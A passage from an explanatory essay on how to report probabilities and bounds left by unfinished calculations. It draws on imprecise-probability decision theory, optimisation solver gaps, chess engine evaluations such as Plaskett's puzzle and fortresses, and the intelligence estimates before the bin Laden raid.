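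An earlier paper, Pittarelli's *Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities* (1988), shows how relying on a single number can go wrong. A container holds objects of which 70 per cent are black and the rest white, and 60 per cent are spheres and the rest cylinders. Nobody knows how many of the white objects are spheres. A player who guesses "white sphere" gains 540 if right and loses 50 if wrong. Maximum entropy gives a white sphere a probability of 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, so the guess has an expected value of about 56, far more than any other guess could have. But the known percentages allow anything from no white spheres to 30 per cent, and if there are none, the player is certain to lose 50. The uncertainty here comes from missing evidence rather than unfinished computation, but the same problem can arise when a calculation is stopped early, as the three estimates of respiratory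 failure showed.

The second complaint is weaker than it looks, because it counts against one way of choosing a single figure, not against giving one. Pittarelli judges the maximum-entropy figure by its distance from the middle of the range, because the middle minimises the expected squared error. But the middle is also a single figure, and in the beach example it is the one that leads the person to go out in the rain. He calculates that, for pairs like A and B, the maximum-entropy figure is on average a third of the way from the middle to the edge, compared with half for a value picked at random.

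Maximum entropy also has a better defence than Pittarelli considers. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, show that the method gives the forecast with the smallest worst-case expected penalty when the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. For other sets of losses, they define a different entropy for each. The person going to the beach has the utilities in the table, not a logarithmic penalty, so this result gives them no special reason to use the standard method. Grünwald and Dawid do not advocate the method themselves, and they warn that planning for the worst case has its own problems.

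### When the range includes the switch point

Pittarelli is right that an estimate can't improve the decision at the last step of his example, once the bounds are 0.55 and 0.95. The problem arises one step earlier, when the train is leaving and both going and staying are still E-admissible. The person has to choose one, and E-admissibility doesn't determine which.

Pittarelli accepts this and mentions several ways to choose, including picking at random, using the midpoint and using maximin, which means taking the option with the best worst outcome. In the beach example, the midpoint leads to going, but an adviser that uses it has gone back to a single figure. Maximin leads to staying instead, because the worst outcome of staying is 0.2 and the worst outcome of going is 0. Maximin also ignores everything the calculation has established about the surviving options. With bounds of 0.01 and 0.51,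 it would still lead to staying, although going is better across nearly the whole range.

Philosophers have had the same argument about credal sets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Jon Williamson's charge that people with imprecise beliefs will be unable to decide when different probabilities in their range favour different actions. It replies that this is no flaw, because the theory is meant to represent options a person can't rank. That seems fair as an account of belief, but it is little help to someone on a station platform who has to decide. Mark Kaplan supports Pittarelli's side better by pointing out that having to name a number doesn't give one a reason to name 0.8. An adviser can respect this by admitting that it offers its figure as a way to choose and not as a finding. The figure is still useful because one average is enough to act on for a single choice, as the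 bin Laden case will show.

Loui and colleagues argue that a wide range is less likely to be wrong but may be useless for a decision, while a single figure settles the decision at a greater risk of error. In their example, a hiker finds a berry. Eating it has a utility of 10 if it is good and −30 if it is bad. Leaving it has a utility of −10 if the hiker gets hungry later and 0 otherwise. All four berries the hiker has eaten before were good, and the hiker got hungry on 3 of 14 trips without eating. At 99 per cent confidence, the chance of a good berry is between 0.35 and 1 and the chance of hunger is between 0 and 0.55, so either choice might be better. The midpoints of the two expected-utility ranges slightly favour leaving the berry.

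Loui and colleagues would lower the confidence level instead. At 75 per cent, the chance of a good berry is between 0.75 and 1 and the chance of hunger is between 0.15 and 0.3. Eating the berry is now worth between 0 and 10 and leaving it between −3 and −1.5, so the hiker should eat it, which is the opposite of the choice based on the midpoints. They would lower the level only as far as necessary to reach a decision, and only while the risk of error is tolerable given the stakes. If the ranges still overlap at that limit, they accept that no choice is mandated.

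Their ranges come from a small sample, and they narrow those ranges by tolerating more error, not by calculating more. Guaranteed bounds can't be narrowed this way because they have no confidence level to lower. But an adviser with records of past calculations could do something similar by reporting a narrower range that had contained the final answer in, say, nine runs out of ten. It would have to label that range so that nobody mistook it for guaranteed bounds.

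### Reporting the range against the switch point

A list of the options that haven't been ruled out is a poor report by itself. If the bounds on the probability of rain were 0.49 and 0.95, going would still be E-admissible, but it could be better than staying by at most 0.016, while staying could be better by up to 0.72. The user needs to know where the range lies relative to the probability at which their choice would change, and how much they could lose with each option.

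At the end of Pittarelli's example, the adviser could tell the person to stay at home, because rain is at least 55 per cent likely on these premises and going makes sense for them only below 50 per cent. The upper limit makes no difference to the decision. One step earlier, the adviser could report that the chance of rain is between 35 and 60 per cent, that this doesn't settle the choice, and that going could be worse than staying by at most 0.16, while staying could be worse than going by at most 0.24. If the person has to leave now, the adviser can add that it would go, based on the midpoint of the range. Someone who would otherwise go can gain at most 0.16 from the finished calculation, so they shouldn't wait if they would lose more than that from the delay.

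Another user may have a different switch point. A neighbour who would go unless rain was at least 70 per cent likely could decide to go as soon as the bounds were 0.35 and 0.6. If the adviser then reported only its latest range, 0.55 to 0.95, the neighbour's choice would seem open again. Pittarelli's adviser could skip combining the two ranges because it was serving one person whose utilities it knew. An adviser that doesn't know the user's switch point should report the combined range, 0.55 to 0.6, and leave the comparison to the user.

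Some decisions have more than one threshold. *Sensitivity Analysis for Threshold Decision Making with Dynamic Networks* (2006) describes a doctor who can withhold treatment, order a test or treat at once, with one threshold between withholding and testing and a higher one between testing and treating. If these were 0.2 and 0.7, a range of 0.3 to 0.8 for the probability of disease would rule out withholding but leave open whether to test first. The doctor could start preparing for both the test and the treatment straight away.

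When the range includes a switch point, the user will want to know how likely further computation is to change the advice. Researchers on diagnostic networks have a measure of this for missing evidence, the "same-decision probability", which is the chance that a decision would stay the same after further observations. *On Robust Trimming of Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) credits the measure to Choi and colleagues. The network supplies the probabilities of those observations. A stopped calculation has no comparable source of probabilities for the results of its unfinished steps, so the adviser would have to estimate them from earlier runs on similar problems.

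## What optimisation solvers and chess engines print when stopped early

Optimisation solvers and chess engines have given ordinary users unfinished answers for decades. An optimisation solver looks for the cheapest plan that meets a set of conditions, such as a delivery schedule. If the user stops it early, it prints the best plan it has found and a proved lower limit on the cost of any plan that meets the conditions. A chess engine that stops early prints a score for the position and a measure of how far it has searched.

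### How a solver proves a limit

Most optimisation solvers use a method called branch and bound. *Introduction and Concepts*, a chapter on optimisation, names it as the basis of the leading programs, including SCIP, Gurobi and CPLEX. Every known general method can take exponentially long in the worst case, so it is normal to stop a solver early.

The difficulty comes from quantities that must be whole numbers, such as the number of vans a firm sends out. Gurobi's *Mixed Integer Programming Basics* explains that the solver drops the whole-number requirement and solves the easier problem that remains, called the "relaxation". The relaxation allows every real plan and many impossible ones, so no real plan can cost less than the relaxation's cheapest plan.

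Suppose the relaxation gives 5.7 vans at a cost of 990. The solver splits the problem into one with at most 5 vans and one with at least 6, then solves the relaxation of each. Suppose this gives costs of 1,040 for at most 5 vans and 1,000 for at least 6. By rounding and other rules of thumb, the solver has also found a workable plan with 6 vans that costs 1,030. It can discard every plan with 5 vans or fewer, since each would cost at least 1,040. Plans with 6 or more might still cost as little as 1,000, so it keeps splitting that part of the problem.

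If the user stops it here, the best plan costs 1,030 and the proved minimum is 1,000. The optimality gap expresses the difference as a share of the best plan's cost. Gurobi's *What is the MIPGap* gives the formula as

gap = |proved limit − cost of best plan| / |cost of best plan|,

which here is 30/1,030, or 2.9 per cent. Further computation can save at most 30.

### One plan and a ceiling on the savings

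The medical program had to make an assumption about its unfinished work before it could give one figure. The solver can give one without such an assumption or a midpoint, because its upper limit is the cost of a plan that the firm can carry out today. That plan costs 1,030 if the prices in the model are right. The range from 1,000 to 1,030 is for the cost of the cheapest possible plan, which the solver may not have found yet.

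If keeping the vans in the yard for another hour would cost more than 30, the most that waiting could save, the firm should send them out now. If the delay would cost less, the firm can't decide from the gap alone, because waiting might save anything from nothing to 30.

Solvers also stop automatically once the gap is small enough. Gurobi's *MIPGap* sets the default at 0.01 per cent, which is about 0.10 on a plan costing 1,030. Excel's Solver add-in has a default of 1 per cent, which Microsoft's *SolverOptions Function* defines as the distance from the best known bound, so it would stop within about 10 of the proved minimum. LINDO's *Optimality Box* recommends such tolerances for large problems, where finding the best plan might take days but finding one within a few per cent of it might take minutes. Reducing the gap to 0.01 per cent is of little use if the firm's estimates of its fuel costs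 could be wrong by 5 per cent.

The wording of Excel Solver's closing message confused some users, who complained that they had found a better plan by hand than the program had. The program had stopped within its tolerance, as designed, but it displayed only a message that it had found a solution. The message now includes the words "within tolerance". Gurobi's closing message still begins "Optimal solution found" and gives the tolerance in brackets, where a hurried user could miss it.

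The guarantee also covers only the plan's cost. A plan that costs within 0.01 per cent of the cheapest may send the vans along entirely different roads from the cheapest plan. A manager who intends to train drivers on the routes shouldn't assume that finishing the calculation would give nearly the same ones.

### When the gap stays open after the best plan is found

A wide gap can mean that the plan is poor or that the proved limit is weak, and the percentage alone doesn't show which. Gurobi's *MIP Logging* shows the log of a run on mas76, a public test problem, in which the gap was wide because the limit was weak. The solver splits the problem into pieces, and the "subproblems" in the table are the pieces it has examined.

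| Best plan so far | Proved limit | Gap | Subproblems examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 157,345 | 38,894 | 75.3% | 0 |
| 60,362 | 38,894 | 35.6% | 0 |
| 41,204 | 38,894 | 5.61% | 0 |
| 40,005 | 38,923 | 2.70% | 0 |
| 40,005 | 39,009 | 2.49% | 0 |
| 40,005 | 40,005 | 0% | 313,128 |

The solver found the cheapest plan before it had examined any subproblems. It then worked through 313,128 of them, which only raised the lower limit on the cost until it met the plan's cost. A user who stopped when the gap between the two was 2.49 per cent would have learned, correctly, that waiting could save at most 996, but waiting would have saved nothing. Gurobi warns that a solver may already have the best plan while the gap is still 40 per cent.

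The midpoint would have been a poor estimate in this run. It is far above the lowest possible cost in the first row and below it by the fourth.

Percentages from different solvers are not comparable either. SCIP divides by the smaller of the two figures, so the delivery plan would have a gap of 3.0 per cent instead of 2.9. The difference is much larger for the first row of the table, where the gap is about 305 per cent by SCIP's formula and 75.3 per cent by Gurobi's. Reporting that "waiting can save at most 30" avoids the problem and answers what the firm wants to know.

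Solvers also report their effort, in seconds and subproblems, but a user can ignore those figures when deciding whether to accept the plan. In its slides, Gurobi (2022) described a problem with 3.4 million variables that its solver finished in 70 seconds through simplification alone. The solver had not finished another problem, with only 56 variables, after 10,000 seconds and 140 million subproblems. The gap on that problem was 0.09 per cent, though someone who knew only the other numbers might expect a bad answer.

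### What the chess score means

A chess engine has no such limit to print. Stockfish, a free engine far stronger than any human player, works roughly as follows, according to its developers' FAQ. It tries each move, each reply to it and so on, down to some depth. Depth counts half-moves, so one move by each player makes a depth of 2. The engine scores the position at the end of each line, then works backwards, taking the best score for whichever player is to move, until it has a score for each move available now. Then it starts again one half-move deeper. This makes it an anytime algorithm, with a recommended move and a score ready whenever the player stops it.

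Chess engines traditionally gave the score in pawns, so +1 meant an advantage worth one pawn. Stockfish's developers have since changed the scale so that +1.0 means a 50 per cent chance of winning, and 0.0 means a draw is almost certain, with winning and losing equally likely.

With perfect play from both sides, every chess position is a win, a draw or a loss, so a finished calculation would give one of those three results. The score an engine prints is an estimate made before the calculation is finished, much like the dynamic probabilities that Good discussed in connection with computer chess.

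Stockfish can also print separate chances of a win, a draw and a loss. Its *WDL model* computes these from the score and the move number, using a formula that the developers fitted to games the engine played against itself. The formula doesn't include search depth, so the spread between the three chances doesn't show how much searching remains, although a player could easily read it that way. If the score is +1.0 after one second and still +1.0 after an hour, the chances are the same, but the player has much better grounds for relying on them after an hour. The chances also describe games between two equally strong copies of Stockfish at a particular speed, so they don't forecast a game between two people at a club.

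### Bounds on the search

Chess engines sometimes print the words "lower bound" and "upper bound". Most engines use a standard protocol, set out in ShredderChess' *Description of the universal chess interface (UCI)* (2006), to communicate with the program that draws the board. An engine can send its search depth, the time taken, the number of positions searched, the best line found and the score, which it can mark as "just a lower bound" or "just an upper bound".

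These marks come from a shortcut. *Complete Implementation of WXF Chinese Chess Rules* (2024) explains that in Chinese chess, a related game, an engine can stop searching a position once its score reaches a certain cutoff, because an exact figure above that level would make no difference. Suppose an engine's last score was +0.40. To save time at the next depth, it may look only for scores between +0.20 and +0.60. If it finds a line worth +0.60, it stops and sends "+0.60, lower bound". It then usually repeats the search with wider limits to get an exact score.

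The mark means that a complete search to this depth would give at least +0.60. It doesn't limit the true value of the position, which may be lost. The solver and the engine share vocabulary, which can understandably confuse a player who has used both, but the solver's lower limit is based on a proof about every possible plan, while the engine's is based on estimated scores at the ends of the lines it searched. A deeper search can overturn those estimates.

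A chess engine can prove a result when its lines reach the end of the game. If it reports mate in 15, it has found a forced win, though a shorter one may exist.

### Plaskett's puzzle at depth 30 and depth 39

The usual display shows the player a score and a depth, such as "−2.84, depth 30". Stockfish discards lines that look poor, searches others less deeply than the stated depth, and follows a few, such as checks, further. At depth 30, it has therefore not checked everything for the next fifteen moves by each side, though the depth sounds like a guarantee that it has. The FAQ estimates that at depth 50, version 15.1 follows about 1.5 of the 20 to 40 moves usually available at each turn. As a result, it can miss a short mate that a simpler program would find at a much lower depth.

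Stopping a chess engine early can change which side its score favours. Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021), in *Chess AI*, gave Stockfish 14 a famous puzzle by Gijs van Breukelen. When players at a tournament in Brussels were shown the puzzle in 1987, only Mikhail Tal, a former world champion, solved it. After 77 seconds, at depth 30, Stockfish's score was −2.84, which the researchers converted to a 16 per cent chance of winning for White. The winning move was not among the engine's top five. After 18 minutes, at depth 39, the score was +3.99 and White's chance of winning was 91 per cent.

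A player who trusted the depth-30 report would have accepted a draw offer from Black and given up a win. "Depth 30" indicates a deep search but gives no sign that the evaluation is about to change.

Maharaj and colleagues attribute the delay to how the engine chooses which lines to search. The solution involves a sacrifice when White is already behind in material, so the engine probably placed it near the end of its list and searched it less deeply than the rest. In a corrected version of the puzzle, White can force mate within 30 half-moves, but Stockfish did not find the winning move until depth 37.

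The researchers also tried Leela Chess Zero, an engine that relies more on a neural network to choose what to search. It examined 60 million positions without finding the mate. Of these, 92.5 per cent followed from one wrong move, and 7.4 per cent, or about 4.4 million, followed from the right one. When the researchers played the right move for the engine, it found the mate after examining 5.5 million positions, so the original search was long enough to find the mate if more of it had followed that move.

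### A steady score can be wrong too

A cautious player might ignore the depth and watch whether the score has stopped changing. This would help with Plaskett's puzzle if the player were prepared to wait 18 minutes. It fails badly for fortresses, positions in which one side has far more material but can't break through, so correct play leads to a draw.

Guid and Bratko (2012), in *Detecting Fortresses in Chess*, examined a drawn fortress position in which White has a queen against a bishop. At every depth from 2 to 20, the engine Rybka put White ahead by 6.74 to 6.80 pawns. An observer would think the calculation had settled and White was winning easily.

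Guid and Bratko draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that when a position is really won, the score should climb as the search goes deeper and gets closer to mate. If the score is high but flat, the stronger side may be making no progress. They tested twelve fortresses from an endgame manual with two engines, and the scores levelled off in every case.

Using the record of past scores to spot drawn positions is clever, but the paper that proposes it also contains a reason for caution. An older version of Rybka gave every winning position with king and rook against king the same score, 4.92, at any depth from 4 upwards, so a flat score can also come from a fault in the engine. A flat score gives a player reason to examine the position more closely but doesn't show that it is drawn.

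A much longer search doesn't necessarily help. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a fortress from a game between two engines in which Stockfish's score was +7 after a search of 11 billion positions. The score stayed above +3, roughly a 99 per cent chance of winning, for more than a hundred moves, but the game was drawn. The paper's own neural network gave a draw a 76 per cent chance. Newer versions of Stockfish recognise some fortresses quickly, but its developers have had little reason to make this a priority. As *Generalisation isn't actually that important* points out, they accept a change only if it passes a test of games against earlier versions, and fortresses are too rare for detecting them to win many games. An engine can therefore choose moves very well and still give misleading scores for some positions.

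Even in ordinary positions, the highest scores from a shallow search tend to be mistakes. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) compared the scores of different starting positions in a form of chess that shuffles the pieces on the back row. None of the three that looked best for White at depth 10 was still in the top three at depth 20. By depth 40, the leading positions all scored about +0.79, and most of the large advantages seen at depth 10 had disappeared.

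### Why the engine prints effort instead of a range

An optimisation solver can drop the requirement that variables be whole numbers, and the answer to this easier problem provably limits the answer to the original. Nobody has found a way to limit the value of an ordinary chess position with similarly little computation. Until the search reaches the end of the game, the guaranteed bounds are usually a loss and a win, which cover every possible result. The difference in what solvers and chess engines print is therefore not simply due to the solver's designers being more candid.

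It is therefore reasonable to print a single score, and printing the depth beside it helps somewhat. A deeper search by the same engine on the same position is usually better, but depth has no fixed relation to error. Depths from different engines also aren't directly comparable, because each engine discards different lines.

Records of past runs could improve the medical program's estimates, and they would also let developers print something better, such as "+0.50, and usually within 0.30 of the depth-40 score". *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* calls for a similar measure, which would be close to an expected shift. Such a measure might have warned a player about Plaskett's puzzle if the records included enough positions with hidden sacrifices. It would not have helped with Rybka's fortress, where the engine was wrong at depth 2 and still wrong at depth 20, with almost the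 same score.

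## The bin Laden estimates and the case for one number

In the spring of 2011, President Obama had to decide whether to send commandos into a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where the CIA suspected Osama bin Laden was living. The evidence was circumstantial, and his advisers disagreed about how strong it was. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, repeat the figures that the journalist Mark Bowden collected for his book on the raid. The leader of the CIA team on the case put the chance that bin Laden was there at 95 per cent. Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, put it at 60. Most people said about 80, and some said 40 or even 30. Obama complained that the discussion gave him "not more certainty but more confusion".

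This range came from disagreement over evidence, not from unfinished calculation. No amount of computing from the same intelligence would have shown whether bin Laden was in the compound, but a clear photograph might have. Friedman and Zeckhauser used the case to argue that, for choosing between courses of action, a range of probabilities is always equivalent to a single figure. If that is also true of ranges left by unfinished calculations, a user who has the best estimate doesn't need the range in order to choose.

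### Where the estimates came from

Morell told Obama that his colleagues had all seen the same intelligence and that their differences came from past experience. Analysts who had spent the previous five years on al-Qaeda were confident after a run of successes. Morell had worked on the mistaken case for Iraqi weapons of mass destruction, and he thought that case had been much stronger than this one. Wei's *Real life probability quiz* reprints an extract from Bowden's book in which Morell said he would not go above 60 per cent even if a human source had reported directly that bin Laden lived there.

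The lowest figures came from a "red team", a group whose job is to look for faults in a case, led by Michael Leiter, the director of the National Counterterrorism Center. Friedman and Zeckhauser give its estimate as 30 or 40 per cent. Admiral William McRaven, who planned the raid, remembers a range. In CTC Sentinel's *A View from the CT Foxhole*, an interview ten years later, he recalls Leiter putting the chance "anywhere between 60% and 40%". When McRaven heard the 40, he thought the mission was off. He acknowledges that his memory may not be exact, but his account shows how a listener can take a range to mean its worse end.

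Other accounts give lower estimates. Allison's *How It Went Down* (2012) puts Leiter at 40 per cent and Vice President Biden and Defense Secretary Robert Gates well below that. In NPR's *Myths And Facts About The Osama Bin Laden Raid* (2012), Bowden said that some experts at the counterterrorism centre were at 20 per cent.

### Why a single choice needs only the average

Friedman and Zeckhauser ask the reader to imagine two urns that look alike. In one, 40 per cent of the marbles are red, and in the other, 80 per cent are. You win a prize if you draw a red marble, but you can't tell which urn is which. Your chance of winning is

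0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6.

An analyst who finds 40 and 80 per cent equally plausible should therefore report 60. If the analyst finds 80 twice as plausible as 40, the case is like having two 80 per cent urns and one 40 per cent urn, and the analyst should report 67.

The average is enough for any single choice between fixed options, because expected utility is linear in the probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a raid is worth 100 if bin Laden is there and −80 if he isn't, while staying away is worth 0. If p is the probability that he is there, the expected utility of the raid is

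100p − 80(1 − p) = 180p − 80.

This is −8 at a probability of 0.4 and 64 at 0.8. The average of the two is 28, which is also the value at 0.6. More generally, if someone gives the probabilities p₁ to pₙ the weights w₁ to wₙ, which add up to 1, the average expected utility is

w₁(180p₁ − 80) + … + wₙ(180pₙ − 80) = 180(w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ) − 80.

The right-hand side depends on the probabilities only through their weighted average, so two groups of advisers with the same average should lead to the same choice, however much the advisers within one group disagree. The decision analyst Howard (1988) had already concluded in *Uncertainty about Probability* that the probability to use for a single event is the mean when no further information is to come.

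With equal weights, the estimates of 40, 60, 80 and 95 per cent average 69. Obama settled on about 50, and Friedman and Zeckhauser infer that he gave the low estimates too much influence. To get 50 while weighting the three higher figures equally, he would have had to put about three-quarters of the weight on the 40. They think the red team's figure deserved less weight, since its members were being sceptical on purpose. Some people thought the team leader had read the evidence too favourably. Dropping both extremes leaves 60 and 80, which average 70, so the dispute over those two estimates hardly affects the answer. Morell's worry is more serious, because if years of success had made most of the group overconfident, averaging their opinions would not correct their shared error.

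Averaging also goes wrong when advisers know different things, as Friedman and Zeckhauser point out. In their example, two analysts start from a 5 per cent chance that a country will attack its neighbour this year. One learns of secret arms imports and moves to 30 per cent, while the other learns of unannounced air force exercises and moves to 40 per cent. The average is 35 per cent, but someone who knew both facts should be above 40. If the facts are independent, both when an attack is coming and when it isn't, Bayes' rule gives about 84 per cent. Two programs that have each finished a different part of one calculation should likewise pool their results before either gives an estimate.

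Many people resist condensing a range because they would rather bet on known odds. Friedman and Zeckhauser answer with another of Daniel Ellsberg's urn problems. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black marbles, and the other holds an unknown mixture. People will often pay extra to bet on red from the known urn, which implies that they think red is less than 50 per cent likely from the unknown one. They will also pay extra to bet on black from the known urn, which implies the same about black, but red and black can't both be less than 50 per cent likely. The argument assumes that people have a single probability for each colour, which someone who represents their belief by a credal set denies.

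Their point about caution is more persuasive. A president who dreads a failed raid should count failure as worse than −80 and leave the probability alone. If an analyst lowers the estimate out of caution, it mixes the two judgements, and the president can no longer tell what the analyst believes about the compound.

### The report Friedman would have given

Intelligence agencies traditionally label an estimate "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to describe the quality of the information behind it. Friedman and Zeckhauser object that such a label has no bearing on whether to take a gamble. Ranges of 50 to 70 per cent and 20 to 100 per cent both average 60 if every value in them is equally likely. Friedman and Zeckhauser propose that analysts instead state how far the estimate could move by a given date, which they call its responsiveness.

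An estimate can rest on poor information and still be unlikely to change. Nicholas Rasmussen, who was on the National Security Council staff, told CTC Sentinel that CIA director Leon Panetta was honest with the White House that the CIA probably had all the intelligence it would get in the near term, though several more months of watching might add something.

Friedman and Zeckhauser illustrate responsiveness with three imaginary reports from April 2011. All three put the chance that bin Laden is in the compound at 70 per cent. The last column gives the expected shift implied by their numbers.

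| Outlook for the next month | Estimate at the end of the month | Expected shift |
|---|---|---|
| No new information | 60, 70 or 80, each equally likely | 7 points |
| Small changes | 0 (5% chance), 50 (20%) or 80 (75%) | 15 points |
| Possibly decisive information | 0 (15% chance), 70 (50%) or 100 (35%) | 21 points |

The possible later estimates in each row average 70, because analysts who expected to be at 75 on average by the end of the month should already be saying 75. An estimate may still be more likely to rise than to fall, as in the middle row, if the falls are large enough to balance the rises. Similarly, if an adviser stops a calculation and reports 0.6, but expects its estimate to average 0.7 after another minute's work, it has not reported its best estimate.

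In NPR's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words*, Friedman described what he wished the analysts had told Obama. They would have put the chance that bin Laden was in the compound at 65 per cent and added that personal estimates ranged from 40 to 95. They would also have addressed how much the estimate was likely to change, saying that after nine months of watching the compound and some forty reviews, it was probably the best they were going to do.

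This version brings back the range. The article had recommended one figure and one statement of responsiveness, and argued that giving the president a range made no sense. The presenter asked whether a president wouldn't immediately want to know who was at the low end, and Friedman replied that he would and should. That seems right, and it is a good reason to include the range, which doesn't change the average but lets the president question the weights used to calculate it.

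Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA analyst on the same programme, opposed giving numbers at all, because "67 per cent" sounds as though the analysts really know what will happen. His fear may be exaggerated, at least for decision makers, since Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) found in later experiments that numerical estimates made decision makers less willing to support risky actions.

### What Obama meant by "50-50"

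The economists John Kay and Mervyn King, who wrote a book together on such decisions, think Friedman and Zeckhauser misread the president. Kay's *The Point Of Probabilities* quotes Obama telling the meeting that it was a flip of the coin and that he couldn't base his decision on any greater certainty. Kay and King think he meant that he would have to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there, not that the probability was 0.5. They rely on his later complaint that he had been getting "probabilities that disguised uncertainty" instead of useful information. King, in *Radical Uncertainty*, says the best starting point would have been to ask "What is going on here?" and warns against "bogus quantification".

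Other remarks by Obama give this reading some support. A week after the raid he called it a "55-45 situation", and immediately explained that nobody could say definitively that bin Laden was there. Ahmad (2020), in *Obama was ‘50-50’ certain about OBL’s presence in Abbottabad*, reports that Obama's memoir describes a "50-50 call", and that Hillary Clinton called it 51–49 after reviewing the risks of a raid. Clinton was describing how close the decision was, not how likely bin Laden was to be in the compound.

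But Obama wasn't rejecting probabilities in general. In the extract that Wei reprints, he says a president is always dealing with them and that he was used to people offering them. Bowden, who interviewed him, told NPR that Obama considered the case basically 50-50 and that, if he acted, he would act on that basis.

Obama may have been asking whether the raid was worth ordering even at 50 per cent. With the invented utilities above, the raid is the better choice at any probability over about 44 per cent. A president with those utilities who was convinced that the chance was at least 50 per cent could order it without settling whether Morell or the team leader was right. Like the person deciding about the beach, he would compare the evidence with a switch point and would not need an exact average.

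Kay and King's objection is weaker for unfinished calculations. King contrasts radical uncertainty, which can't be quantified, with "resolvable" uncertainty, which a person can remove by looking something up or represent by a known probability distribution. The 87,653rd digit of pi is resolvable, and so is a subproblem the medical program will solve in another five seconds. The charge of bogus quantification could still apply to an adviser that turns its bounds into one figure without any record of how similar calculations ended.

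### Bounds that come without weights

Each figure in the White House discussion was somebody's opinion, so a listener could weigh it by that person's reasons and record. The ends of a guaranteed range are limits on the answer, not anyone's opinion of what it is. The medical program's calculation gave no reason to think that its lower limit of 0.53 was a plausible answer, and its best estimate depended on its assumptions about the unsolved part of the problem.

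Friedman and Zeckhauser use the midpoint of a range when nothing favours any part of it, but this can exaggerate small probabilities. Official intelligence estimates have used "remote" for the lowest band of probabilities. If the word means anything from 0 to 10 per cent, the midpoint is 5 per cent. Friedman and Zeckhauser say this may often be a gross exaggeration, for instance of the short-term risk that North Korea will launch a nuclear attack. They attribute the problem to a vocabulary that doesn't distinguish one in ten from one in a million. Better vocabulary would not fix the medical program's estimate for a rare complication, where the midpoint exaggerated the risk even more.

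The assumption that "no value is more likely than another" is also less neutral than it sounds. Someone who spreads belief evenly over the probabilities from one in a million to one in ten gets an average of 5 per cent. Someone who treats each tenfold step in that range as equally likely gets just under 1 per cent. The claim that a range always implies a single figure is therefore too strong, because the figure depends on how the values are weighted, and people can reasonably choose different weights.

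People have long disagreed about where the weights should come from. Loui wonders why someone who is unsure of a probability should be sure of the weights on its possible values, and notes that a small error in those weights can change a decision too. *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (2013) replies that the model that produced a probability already contains information about its accuracy. That is a good answer when evidence is missing, because a diagnostic network can calculate the probability of each result of a further test. But an adviser that stops a calculation early has to get its weights from records of earlier runs, which are outside the model.

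Friedman and Zeckhauser have a stronger argument about who should do the weighting. They wanted the analysts to combine the estimates, because the analysts understood the evidence and one another better than the president did. Similarly, a stopped program has a record of which subproblems it solved and their answers, while the doctor sees only two limits. If someone has to turn those limits into a single figure, the program can usually do it better than the doctor, as long as it shows the assumption it used.

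### When one choice is not the end of it

In a footnote, Friedman and Zeckhauser limit their claim to choosing among options "right now". They accept that "between 0 and 100 per cent" and "50 per cent" may call for different actions if the decision maker can wait. The first suggests looking for more information, while the second may come from carefully weighing evidence that is unlikely to change.

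Allison explains that most ways of learning more about the Abbottabad compound also made bin Laden more likely to discover the surveillance. McRaven recalls that if the raid had not gone ahead in roughly the first two weeks of May, the helicopters would have had to wait about four months for cooler weather. By contrast, the user of a program that needs another 15 seconds can often wait, and so will more often need to know what the average leaves out.

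The derivation also assumes that the user makes one choice and then has no more use for the figure. Suppose an adviser is still calculating the success rate of a medical procedure, and the finished figure will be either 0.1 or 0.9, with equal probability. Its best estimate is 0.5. A clinic that plans to treat two patients might square this and conclude that the chance of two successes is 0.25. But the same rate applies to both patients, so the chance is

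0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.9² = 0.005 + 0.405 = 0.41.

Howard gives a similar warning about nuclear power plants. If one plant in a group fails, the probability that a second will fail may rise significantly, even if it was initially low, because the first failure is evidence about a rate they share. An adviser whose figure will go into another calculation should therefore pass on the possible values and their weights. If it has no weights, it can pass on the bounds, which in the clinic's case would put the chance of two successes between 0.01 and 0.81.

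Friedman and Zeckhauser don't extend their argument to amounts, such as the number of casualties in a military operation, but many unfinished calculations are about amounts. Suppose a firm has 1,100 to spend on a repair, and an unfinished calculation puts the cost between 900 and 1,300. Reporting only the midpoint, 1,100, would make the repair look just affordable, although half the range is above the firm's budget. The average cost would be enough for the decision only if every extra unit of cost harmed the firm equally, but the first unit above 1,100 does far more harm than the one before it.

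## A 12 per cent famine forecast and what a precise figure implies

Suppose a forecaster's best guess, made off the top of their head, is that there is a 12 per cent chance the United Nations will declare a famine in South Sudan this year. Because "12 per cent" sounds like the result of study, they may prefer to say "10 per cent" or "pretty unlikely". Gregory Lewis (2020), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, argues that they should keep the 12 and say how far they expect it to move, for example "if I spent another 5 hours on this I'd expect to move by 6%".

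The addition is an expected shift, close to what Friedman and Zeckhauser wanted intelligence analysts to report. Five hours' work on a famine forecast would include both thinking and reading harvest reports, so the 6 points cover both computational and evidential uncertainty. A stopped program's expected shift comes only from calculation, but it is worked out the same way.

### What rounding loses

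Lewis accepts that there is a reason to round, since a doctor who has seen one of seven patients recover shouldn't report a recovery rate of 14.285 per cent without comment. But rounding discards information to signal doubt, and the signal is unclear. "10 per cent" may mean exactly 10 or about 10, and a listener who hears "roughly 10" can't tell whether 30 would surprise the speaker.

The direct loss of accuracy from rounding is usually small. Researchers often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If 0.12 is the right probability, a forecaster who reports it can expect a score of 0.12 × 0.88, or about 0.106. Reporting 0.10 instead adds (0.12 − 0.10)², or 0.0004, to the expected score.

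Lewis cites two papers on how rounding affects forecasters' scores. Rounding to seven levels made everyone's scores significantly worse. Rounding to the nearest 10 per cent worsened the scores of "superforecasters", the most accurate group, but had no detectable effect on the others. He thinks the others also lost some accuracy, but too little for a statistical test to detect. Someone who can't reliably tell a 42 per cent chance from a 43 per cent one may still choose correctly between them slightly more often than not, and rounding removes that information.

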